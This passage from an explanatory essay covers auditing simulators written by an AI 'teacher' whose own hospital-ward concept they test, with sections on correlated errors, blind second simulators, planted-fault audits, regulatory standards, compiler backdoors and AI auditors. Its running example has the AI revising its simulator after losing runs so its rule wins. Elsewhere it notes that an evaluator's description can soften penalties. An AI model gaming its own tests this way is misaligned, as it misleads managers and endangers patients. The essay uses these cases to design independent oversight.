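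Mixed pairs did best in almost all of the comparisons, though often by a smaller margin. On another task, where the average program failed once in 100,000 tests, the factors were 212, 119 and 407, far below the 100,000 expected if the programs had failed independently. The three tasks were small mathematical problems with known answers. The advantage may also have shrunk since then, because many programmers now write code with AI.

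### What correlation does to agreement

Suppose the managers ask a yes-or-no question, such as whether the holding rule would prevent at least ten readmissions a week. Two simulators each get such questions wrong with probability *p*, and their errors have correlation *r*.

Let *X* be 1 if the first simulator is wrong and 0 if it is right, and let *Y* be the same for the second. Each has mean *p* and variance *p*(1 − *p*), so their covariance is *r* · *p*(1 − *p*). The probability that both are wrong is the mean of *XY*, which equals the product of the two means plus the covariance:

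*P*(both wrong) = *p*² + *r* · *p*(1 − *p*)

If *p* is 0.1, this gives:

| Correlation *r* | Probability that both are wrong | Probability that the answer is wrong when they agree |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 1.2% |
| 0.25 | 0.0325 | 3.8% |
| 0.5 | 0.055 | 6.0% |
| 1 | 0.1 | 10% |

If the simulators' errors have a correlation of 0.5, both are wrong at the same time more than five times as often as they would be if the errors were independent. If the correlation is 1, the simulators always agree, and the managers learn nothing from the second one.

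For a pair of hospital simulators, *r* has to be measured, and testing both on the false decoy concepts described earlier would give a rough estimate. If both simulators keep passing the same decoys, their errors are correlated.

### Two driving simulators

Car makers can buy simulators from competing companies, and these simulators should at least have separate code. In *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic*, Borg, Ben Abdessalem and colleagues (2020) used two of them, PreScan and Pro-SiVIC, to run the same tests on PeVi, a system that warns drivers about pedestrians. In each simulator, an optimiser varied the speed of the car and the position, direction and speed of one pedestrian until it had found 400 collisions or near misses. The researchers counted a case as unsafe if PeVi also failed to detect the pedestrian.

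| Simulator in which the optimiser searched | Unsafe cases found | Still unsafe in the other simulator |
|---|---|---|
| PreScan | 229 | 78 (34%) |
| Pro-SiVIC | 236 | 212 (90%) |

The researchers had already reduced the scene to a straight road with no buildings, to make the two versions as similar as possible. Of the 151 PreScan cases that turned out safe in Pro-SiVIC, 106 no longer involved even a near miss. In the other 45, PeVi detected the pedestrian after all.

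Without tests on a real road, nobody can tell which simulator was right. Part of the mismatch may come from the search, because an optimiser that looks for dangerous cases in PreScan will also collect some that are dangerous only because of a fault in PreScan. Those cases should not be dangerous in another simulator. The only conclusion about PeVi that held in both simulators was that it does badly when the car is travelling at 72 km/h or more.

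How much the simulators disagreed also depended on the measure. The pedestrian's distance from PeVi's warning area was usually similar in both. The estimated time to a collision, which relies on each company's model of the sensors, often differed by several seconds. Borg and colleagues recommend using more than one simulator and choosing measures that depend as little as possible on a simulator's internals. For the hospital, that means counting readmissions and hours of waiting, which any ward simulator can compute. A count of rushed discharges would be a poor choice because that category exists only in the AI's program.

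### Climate models and their relatives

Climate scientists can compare dozens of simulators, but many are related. Sanderson, Knutti and Caldwell (2015) report in *A Representative Democracy to Reduce Interdependency in a Multi-Model Ensemble* that more than a quarter of the models they studied used some version of the same atmosphere model. One model, FIO-ESM, had the same atmosphere, ocean, sea ice and land code as another, CCSM4, and added ocean waves. Stanley (2023) describes in *Family trees clarify relationships among climate models* how Kuma and colleagues traced the code of 167 models and sorted them into 12 families, whose members tend to give similar results.

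Copying makes sense for each research group, because writing a new ocean or atmosphere model takes enormous effort. But it makes counting how many models agree misleading. If five closely related models predict the same rainfall, their agreement is closer to one piece of evidence than to five, and *Climate model genealogy* (2013) argues that this problem largely goes unnoticed. Abramowitz and colleagues cite a study in which sharing even a single component brought the results of two models measurably closer.

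Averaging related models also stops helping fairly soon. According to RealClimate (2018), a blog by climate scientists, Knutti and colleagues showed that the average doesn't improve after 10 or 15 models. Correlated errors would produce this pattern. If *n* models have errors of equal variance, and each pair has correlation *r*, then the error of their average has a variance of

*r* + (1 − *r*)/*n*

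times that of a single model. With *r* = 0.5, two models reduce the variance to 0.75 and ten reduce it to 0.55, but even a thousand can't get it below 0.5.

There is no agreed way to give related models less weight. *Credible Discourse on Climate Policy* (2026) quotes the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change as finding that no universal, robust method for weighting climate models exists. A hospital with two simulators has even less basis for choosing weights. If one predicts 20 fewer readmissions and the other predicts no change, averaging them would give a reduction of 10, which neither simulator predicts. The managers would do better to find out why the two differ.

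### Building it blind

A second ward simulator is most useful if its builders don't know what the AI teacher expects it to show. The hospital could go about it like this:

1. People fix the question and the outcome. The managers decide to count readmissions and hours of waiting in the emergency department. To avoid giving the concept away, they ask about several policies: holding patients on crowded wards, holding patients on quiet wards, phoning patients the day after they leave, and adding ten beds.
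2. Builders who have never heard of the concept write the specification from outside sources. They can use published studies of readmission, another hospital's records, and interviews with nurses who missed the AI's lesson. They give a source for every number.
3. Different model families or human teams write the code. If the builders use AI agents, none should belong to the same family as the AI teacher. Given what Almeida and colleagues found, a person might write the part that computes readmissions. The builders also write their own tests, because tests can share an error with the code.
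4. Both sides seal their predictions. Each gives its numbers to somebody outside both projects before seeing the other's. Otherwise the second team may start hunting for bugs only because its answer looks odd next to the first.
5. An analyst traces each disagreement to a cause, by moving one component at a time from one simulator to the other and rerunning it.

Coding agents have made the third step faster than it was for Knight and Leveson's students, who spent about 48 hours each on their programs, or for Borg and colleagues, who needed a two-month research visit to move their tests from one simulator to the other. The second step is still slow, because it takes people who know how wards work and have time to read. Skipping it and asking five AI models to each write a program from the existing specification would produce five programs with the same 30%.

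Blinding is also easy to spoil. A question sheet that mentions "wards more than 90% full" reveals half the concept, and an agent with access to the hospital's files may find the AI's lesson. The builders also have to feel free to report an unwelcome result, which depends partly on who employs them.

### What if the builders leave out what matters?

A defender could object that this procedure biases the test against the AI. People who have never heard of rushed discharge may well build a simulated ward in which crowding has no effect on readmissions. The holding rule would then fail in their simulator even if everything the AI teaches is true.

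The complaint is fair, because leaving a cause out of a simulator can embed an assumption just as much as writing one in. A simulator that can't represent the concept would fail it even if the concept were correct, so the failure would be no more informative than the win in version 6.

The way around this is to let the second simulator represent the variables that the concept needs without fixing their effects. Somebody who knows the concept, and isn't one of the builders, gives them a long list of things to include. It might cover age, illness, day of the week, number of nurses, how crowded the ward is when a patient is ready to leave, and how long the patient then waits. Nothing on the list indicates which items matter. The builders might then write:

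chance of readmission = *a* + *b* × illness + *c* × crowded + *d* × crowded × held

Here "crowded" is 1 if the ward was crowded when the patient became ready to leave and 0 otherwise, and "held" is 1 if the staff kept the patient until the crowding eased. The AI's program is a special case of this formula, with *a* = 0.10, *b* = 0, *c* = 0.20 and *d* = −0.20. If crowded wards simply have sicker patients, *b* is positive, and *c* and *d* are 0. The builders don't have to choose between these theories in advance.

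The builders can estimate *b* and *c* from records, but not *d*, because staff rarely hold patients who are ready to leave. They therefore have to report a range of results, from *d* = 0, where waiting does nothing, to *d* = −*c*, where it removes all the extra risk. But *d* could also be positive, since a longer stay gives a patient more time to catch an infection. The second simulator shows where data are missing, but it can't make up for them.

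This approach has two difficulties. With a longer list of variables, it's more likely that one will look important by chance, so the builders need to check their estimates on records they haven't used. Some AI-taught concepts may also involve a quantity that nobody else would think to list. The AI then has to explain how to calculate that quantity from a patient's records, which makes the second simulator less independent. The AI should still have no say in the size or direction of the effect.

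### Two readmission rates

In the ward case, the managers ask a team at another hospital to build the second simulator. The team uses its own records, which include transfers between wards. The raw return rates happen to be the same there, at 30% for patients who leave crowded wards and 10% for the rest.

The team then adjusts for how ill the patients were on admission. It doesn't adjust for later illness because a crowded ward might make people sicker during their stay, and adjusting for that would hide a real effect. Patients as ill as those on the crowded wards come back 24% of the time even after leaving a quiet ward. Illness explains 14 of the 20 percentage points, which leaves 6 for crowding, so *c* is 0.06.

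When the managers open the sealed predictions, they find:

| Prediction | AI's simulator | Second simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Readmissions prevented by 100 holds a week | 20 | 0 to 6 |
| Average hold at which the rule uses as many bed-days as it frees | 1 day | At most about 7 hours |
| Held patients who come back, out of 62 in the planned trial | About 6 | 15 to 19 |

The analyst swaps components from the second team's simulator into the AI's program. With the second team's arrivals and lengths of stay, scaled to the same 100 crowded discharges a week, the program still predicts 20. With the second team's readmission rates, it predicts 6 at most. The disagreement therefore comes entirely from the readmission rates.

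The discrepancy between 20 and 6 points could still reflect a real difference between the hospitals, since the second may be better at sending people home from a crowded ward. To check, the analyst makes the same adjustment for illness in the first hospital's records and again finds a gap of about 6 points. The AI had compared crowded and quiet wards without allowing for illness, which accounted for most of its 20-point gap.

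Both simulators still rely on hospital records, which describe illness only roughly, so some of the remaining 6 points may be due to illness too.

The hospital's planned trial is too small to show whether holding patients lowers their readmission rate from 30% to 24%, which would take about 860 patients in each group. But the managers don't need to know this to decide about one-day holds, because 100 one-day holds use 100 bed-days, and preventing 6 readmissions frees only 30. They need to know whether the AI's much larger effect is real, and 62 patients in each group are enough for that. If only 6 of the 62 held patients come back, the second simulator is probably wrong. If 17 do, the AI's simulator probably is.

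## Auditing the simulator and the people and systems behind it

The hospital's analyst has done nearly all the checking so far. The analyst works for the managers who agreed to the AI's outcome measure, and has seen the result of every run. Doctors could reasonably question whether to trust the analyst's word, whether they dislike the holding rule or want it to start on Monday. In an audit, someone from outside the project examines the simulator, its history, and the people and AI systems that produced it.

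### The order of an audit

An audit should go in a fixed order, so that nobody can adjust the simulator or the pass mark after seeing an awkward result.

1. Freeze the simulator. The hospital saves the program, its input data, its settings and its random seeds (the starting numbers that fix its random draws). It then gives an outsider a hash of the files, a short string that changes if anybody alters a single character. It freezes the pass mark at the same time.
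2. Hand everything over. The auditor gets the code, the data, the provenance record and the discarded runs. In the ward case, the discarded runs are the ones in which the holding rule lost. Builders often hold back this kind of material. *Autonomous Research Agents* covers 24 AI research systems, of which 83% had public code but only 38% came with the seeds or execution records that somebody would need to reproduce a run.
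3. Let the auditor choose new scenarios. The AI picked winter weeks. The auditor might pick a week in July, or one in which an infection closes a ward, and should write down roughly what ought to happen before running it. Nobody tells the AI teacher the choice in advance.
4. Publish the disagreements. The builder replies to each finding in writing, and readers see both the finding and the reply. If the report contained only agreed findings, the builder could suppress any finding by refusing to agree.

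The builder can still repair the program afterwards, but each repaired version needs its own freeze and fresh scenarios.

### Testing the auditor with planted faults

Planted faults can test both an auditor and the analyst's search. Somebody other than the auditor and the AI teacher should plant them in a copy of the simulator, without telling the auditor how many there are. Bugs from other hospitals' programs are good ones to plant, unlike the ward program's own past bugs, which the auditor can look up in its version history.

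Suppose the auditor finds 16 of 20 planted faults. The best estimate of the detection rate is 80%, but 20 faults are a small sample. With *p* for the share found, *n* for the number planted and *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence, Wilson's method gives a range of

[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

which comes to 58% to 92%.

If the auditor also found eight real faults, the managers can estimate that the program had about ten (8/0.8), so two probably remain. Across the range of detection rates, the estimated total runs from 9 to 14. If the auditor found no real faults, and the managers had thought there was an even chance of one serious fault, that chance falls to 17% at a detection rate of 80%, but only to 30% at a rate of 58%.

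All of this assumes that the real faults resemble the planted ones. The same 16 out of 20 might break down like this:

| Kind of fault | Planted | Found |
|---|---|---|
| Coding errors, such as a stay in hours where the program expects days | 12 | 12 |
| Data errors, such as a missing month of records | 5 | 4 |
| Unsupported assumptions, such as an infection rate without a source | 3 | 0 |

This auditor is excellent at finding coding errors but may be useless at finding unsupported assumptions, the faults that worry the managers most. It missed all three that were planted, but three are too few to be sure, since an auditor who finds half of all unsupported assumptions would still miss three in a row one time in eight. If the auditor finds only 10% of them, a clean report would lower the managers' estimate of the chance that one is present only from 50% to 47%. Even a good score on planted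 assumptions might not carry over to the ones an AI teacher writes, because a person invented the planted ones and another person could see what was odd about them.

The test also has to count false alarms, because an auditor could find all 20 faults by objecting to every line. If the auditor makes 56 complaints and 16 are right, 2 in 7 complaints are worth the managers' time.

### Who counts as independent

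Engineers have a standard answer to the question of who may check whose work. IEEE's *System, Software, and Hardware Verification and Validation* (2016), usually called IEEE 1012, distinguishes technical, managerial and financial independence. It also sorts systems into four integrity levels according to how likely and how serious a failure would be, with more checks at the higher levels. NASA's *Independent Verification and Validation Technical Framework* (2023) refers its staff to IEEE 1012 for definitions, and NASA's *SWE-141*, a software requirement, gives the three kinds of independence a practical meaning:

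- Technical: the checkers had no part in developing the software.
- Managerial: they answer to a separate chain of command and decide for themselves what to analyse, how and when.
- Financial: the developer doesn't control their budget.

NASA also excludes any company associated with the developer. It requires independent checks for human spaceflight, for projects that cost more than $1 billion, and for some cheaper ones that can tolerate little risk. A project that can't get NASA's funding for the checks has to pay for them itself or get a formal waiver. NASA reports that problems in the Space Shuttle and the International Space Station turned up well into operations, even though its best engineers had worked on both.

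The hospital engineer who reviewed version 6 would fail on managerial independence, and having sat through the AI's lesson doesn't help either.

These rules were written for people and companies, and they can miss cases where the auditor and the developer rely on the same AI. An outside firm with its own budget could look independent on all three counts and still audit the simulator with the same language model that wrote it. On any sensible reading, the audit would not be technically independent, but an organisation chart would not show this. Auditors should therefore declare which models they use and for what.

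### How much scrutiny official standards demand

Several official standards tie the amount of checking to the stakes. In its *Standard for Models and Simulations*, NASA rates a simulation on how bad a wrong decision would be and how far the decision depends on the simulation:

| Influence of the simulation | Negligible harm | Minor | Moderate | Significant | Catastrophic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
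| Controlling (no other information) | Low | Discretion | Full | Full | Full |
| Significant | Low | Discretion | Discretion | Full | Full |
| Moderate | Low | Discretion | Discretion | Discretion | Full |
| Minor | Low | Low | Low | Discretion | Discretion |
| Negligible | Low | Low | Low | Low | Discretion |

"Full" marks the clear candidates for all 43 of the standard's requirements. "Discretion" leaves the choice to the project's managers and NASA's technical authority, and "Low" means there is no pressing reason to comply.

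A patient who waits too long in the emergency department could suffer severe injury or die, which NASA would class as significant or catastrophic. The ward program therefore belongs under "Full" while the managers have only simulations to rely on. If they based their decision mainly on the trial results, the program's influence would be minor and compliance would become discretionary.

Under the table, credible results from another model can lower a simulation's influence from controlling to significant, which moves a decision with moderate consequences from "Full" to "Discretion". This is a weakness when the teacher is an AI, because it could produce another model in minutes. Whoever applies the table has to check whether the second model is independent before giving it any credit.

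NASA then rates the simulation on 11 factors, from 0 (insufficient evidence) to 4. A validation rating above 1 requires the concept behind the model to be sound. The ward program would probably get 0 however well it matches past readmissions, because the existence of the hidden state is what's in dispute. NASA doesn't require a technical review, but decision makers must hear the findings of any review that takes place. The top rating for review requires independent reviewers to reproduce the validation results.

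NASA's 2026 handbook comes nearest to addressing AI influence. In its three examples, AI is the model, produces the model's inputs, or automates part of the work. Assessors must consider how AI's role affects credibility, and decision makers must be told about the risk. None of the examples covers an AI whose own idea is being tested in the model.

For medical devices, the American Society of Mechanical Engineers published its V&V 40 standard in 2018, and the FDA built on it in *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions* (2023). As the FDA explained in a 2024 webinar, a manufacturer starts with a question about the real world, such as whether an implant will resist fracture under the worst expected load, and states how the simulation will help answer it. The risk depends on how much the simulation influences the decision and how much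 harm a wrong decision could cause. Higher risk calls for more rigorous evidence, which might mean testing many samples in the laboratory instead of one.

The FDA recommends that manufacturers justify their plan for checking the model, and get the agency's comments on it, before carrying it out. This serves much the same purpose as fixing the pass mark in advance. The guidance covers models based on physics or other first principles and excludes stand-alone machine learning, so its scope depends on the kind of model, not who wrote it. *FDA Issues Detailed Guidance for Biopharma Industry*, a summary by the law firm Faegre Drinker, describes a similar risk rating in the FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on AI models for decisions about drugs.

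Self-driving cars are the closest parallel to the ward case, because one manufacturer may supply both the driving system and the simulator that tests it. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) governs the approval of driving systems for fully automated vehicles. Part 4 of its Annex III sets out how to assess the credibility of the "virtual toolchain" (the simulation models and tools) and what documents the manufacturer must supply. Manufacturers must also weigh how much the simulated results influence the safety assessment against the harm an error could do. According to a UK government memorandum, the approval authority uses the detailed tests in Annex III to verify the system's performance. The European Commission (2026) amended the annex in March, adding specifications that the authorities or their technical services must assess.

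In June 2026, a UN forum adopted the first international rules for fully driverless systems. According to UN News (2026), manufacturers must have audited safety management systems, and their virtual testing tools must meet strict credibility criteria. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) adds that manufacturers must keep monitoring the vehicles in service, which gives the authorities a chance to notice if the simulations were wrong.

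Regulators are used to builders with an interest in the result, and they respond by requiring paperwork and outside assessors. Most of that would work for the ward program too, but none of these schemes seems to anticipate that the system under test might write the simulator. A car company can ask its simulation team why they chose a number, whereas an AI teacher can produce a fluent reason for any number, whether or not that was its reason at the time.

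### Checking one tool with another

Computer security has an older version of this problem. A compiler translates source code, which people can read, into machine code, which a computer can run. In 1984, Ken Thompson described a sabotaged compiler that adds a back door to the login program. It also adds the sabotage to any new copy of itself, even when the compiler's source code is clean. Reading the source code therefore doesn't reveal the sabotage, and rebuilding the compiler doesn't remove it, because the suspect compiler is the only tool available to build the new copy.

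David A. Wheeler's answer, which he set out in full in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2009), is to bring in an unrelated compiler:

1. Compile the suspect compiler's source code with the unrelated compiler. The machine code will look different from the suspect's, but it should behave in the same way.
2. Use this new compiler to compile the same source code again.
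3. Compare the result with the suspect compiler, bit by bit.

If the suspect has not been sabotaged and was built by compiling that source with itself, the two should be identical, because compilers that behave alike produce the same machine code from the same source as long as the process involves no randomness. A match shows that the suspect corresponds to its source, unless the unrelated compiler contains matching sabotage, but the suspect can still have many other faults. Wheeler gave a formal proof and tested the method on four compilers, including the widely used GCC and a small, deliberately sabotaged compiler, whose sabotage the method detected.

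An auditor can use this for the narrow purpose of confirming that the program the managers ran was built from the code the auditor read. The auditor rebuilds the program from the frozen source with different tools, runs it with the frozen seeds, and should get the same patient counts as the managers did.

Two separately written simulators, however, seldom have one correct output to agree on. Even if both follow the same model, they will draw random numbers in a different order. Their averages over 1,000 simulated weeks could differ by about 0.4 readmissions through chance alone, so a bias of 0.2 would go unnoticed. Longer runs would shrink that margin, but independent teams also make different assumptions for good reasons, and no number of runs will remove the resulting differences. Wheeler's method also wouldn't find the ward program's problem, because it detects machine code that doesn't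 match its source, and the 30% is in the source, where anyone can read it.

### AI systems as auditors

Few hospitals could afford a team of people to do all this by hand, so AI auditors are tempting. Shrikant, Andelfinger and Cai (2026), in *LLM-Assisted Credibility Scoring for Simulation Models from Raw Time-Series via Automatic Visualization*, describe one called AutoCred. It uses a language model, ChatGPT-5.1, for every step. The model reads a description of the simulator and works out how the output ought to behave. It turns those expectations into indicators with weights, writes code to plot the output, interprets the plots and gives each indicator a score from 0 to 1. The credibility of a run is

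*A* = Σ *wₖsₖ*

where *wₖ* is the weight of indicator *k* and *sₖ* its score. The final figure is the average over all runs. For a simulated flock of birds, one run scored 0.35 × 0.96 + 0.30 × 0.94 + 0.20 × 0.93 + 0.15 × 0.95, or about 0.95.

AutoCred was good at detecting broken simulations. A model of wolves and sheep scored 94% to 95% when both populations survived, as they should according to its description, and 9% to 11% with settings that made the wolves die out.

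A test with simulated asset prices is more worrying for an audit. Shrikant and colleagues required the simulator to show a "leverage effect", in which bad news makes prices more volatile than good news does. The simulator treats good and bad news alike, so it can't produce this effect. It scored 83.8% to 86.9% when the description didn't mention the limitation, and 90.5% to 92.6% when it did. The researchers count this as a success, because AutoCred evaluated the simulator against its stated assumptions. But it also means that whoever writes the description can reduce the penalty for a missing effect by disclosing it.

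In the ward case, the AI teacher would write the description. If it stated that patients who leave full wards come back three times as often, and that holding them removes the extra risk, the output would match it perfectly. AutoCred doesn't read code, so it couldn't detect that one line produces the whole saving. AutoCred's single score is also a weakness. NASA advises against combining ratings of different factors. In a combined score, the total could still be 95% if an indicator with 5% of the weight scored zero.

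AutoCred checks its own work for consistency, and it caught the problem when the researchers tampered with its weights. But the same model does both the work and the checking, so a misreading of the description could go undetected at every step.

Using a second model from the same company is only a partial remedy. When Anthropic assessed Claude Opus 4.8, it used the preceding model, Opus 4.7, to summarise training records and score some of the results. Anthropic acknowledged that the scores might inherit Opus 4.7's biases, and tested whether Opus 4.7 scored work more leniently when it was labelled as Claude's. That test can detect favouritism, but not a mistake that both models share. A related model can still be a useful critic. Another Anthropic model, Mythos Preview, read a late draft of the assessment and pointed out that none of the evaluations tested for gaming of the training process.

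Planted faults can show how much a second auditor adds. Suppose two auditors each find 16 of 20 faults. If their misses were independent, the expected number of faults missed by both would be 0.8 (20 × 0.2 × 0.2). If they miss the same four, the second auditor has found nothing new. Comparing misses seems a better way to judge how much a second model adds than checking which company made it, though choosing models from different companies is a sensible start. The hospital should give each model the code and the logs as well as the description.

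### Auditing what nobody understands

The hardest objection to auditing is that an auditor who doesn't understand the concept can't judge its simulator. Rushed discharge is an easy case because a nurse can understand it in a minute. But an AI might teach a score that combines 400 measurements and has no everyday meaning. The auditor could then read every line of the simulator and still not know whether it was a fair test.

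The objection is right about part of the audit:

| The auditor can check without the concept | The auditor needs the concept to judge |
|---|---|
| Whether the frozen program gives the reported results | Whether the code expresses the concept that the AI taught |
| Whether patients and beds add up | Whether something the program leaves out matters |
| Whether the saving vanishes when one line changes | Whether the new value in that line is a fair one |
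| Whether the AI changed the program after its rule lost | Whether the change corrected a real mistake |
| Whether sealed predictions came true | Whether the concept was supposed to apply in those cases |

Any auditor can see from the fourth row that the AI raised the extra risk in version 4, after three losses. The AI might reply that the earlier versions had wrongly counted patients whose ward emptied an hour before they left. To judge that reply, the auditor has to know what is supposed to make a discharge rushed.

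Taking the AI's lesson would help an auditor understand the concept, but the auditor would then have been taught by the AI under examination. The hospital could use two auditors instead. One never hears the lesson and works through the left-hand column. The other takes the lesson and works through the right-hand column. Neither sees the other's findings until both have handed them in. The hospital can also test whether the second auditor has understood the concept by planting faults that only someone who understands it would notice. For example, in one copy of the ward program, the hidden state might begin when a patient arrives on a full ward instead of when a patient leaves one.

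If nobody can pass such a test, the right-hand column stays blank. Of the checks on the left, only the sealed predictions then provide much evidence about whether the concept is true, and only if they concern real patients. The AI also has to state beforehand which patients the concept covers, or it could excuse every failure afterwards. Some true concepts may not meet this standard for years, but an AI's claim to see something that people can't check is a poor basis for deciding who gets a hospital bed.

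### The scope of the ward audit

In the ward case, the hospital's board hires an outside auditor and pays the bill, so that the managers control neither the work nor the money. The scope fits on a page:

- Files to freeze: version 6, the analyst's copy with the emergency department queue, and the second team's simulator, which gets the same treatment as the AI's.
- Material to hand over: versions 1 to 5 with their scores, the session logs and prompts, and all the hospital's records, including the transfers that the AI dropped.
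- Independence: the auditor hasn't heard the AI's lesson and uses no model from the AI teacher's family. A colleague takes the lesson and works separately.
- Planted faults: ten coding errors, ten data errors and ten unsupported assumptions, plus a copy with no planted faults to count false alarms.
- New scenarios: the auditor's choice, including summer weeks and holds of different lengths.
- Assumptions: a source for every number, starting with the 30%, and a fresh attempt at the second team's adjustment for illness.
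- People: when the managers, the engineer and the analyst each heard the lesson, and what each of them stands to gain from the result.
- The trial: whether the coin tosses, the group sizes and the sealed predictions stay as the hospital wrote them down.
- Disagreements: the auditor's findings, with the replies from the AI and both teams.
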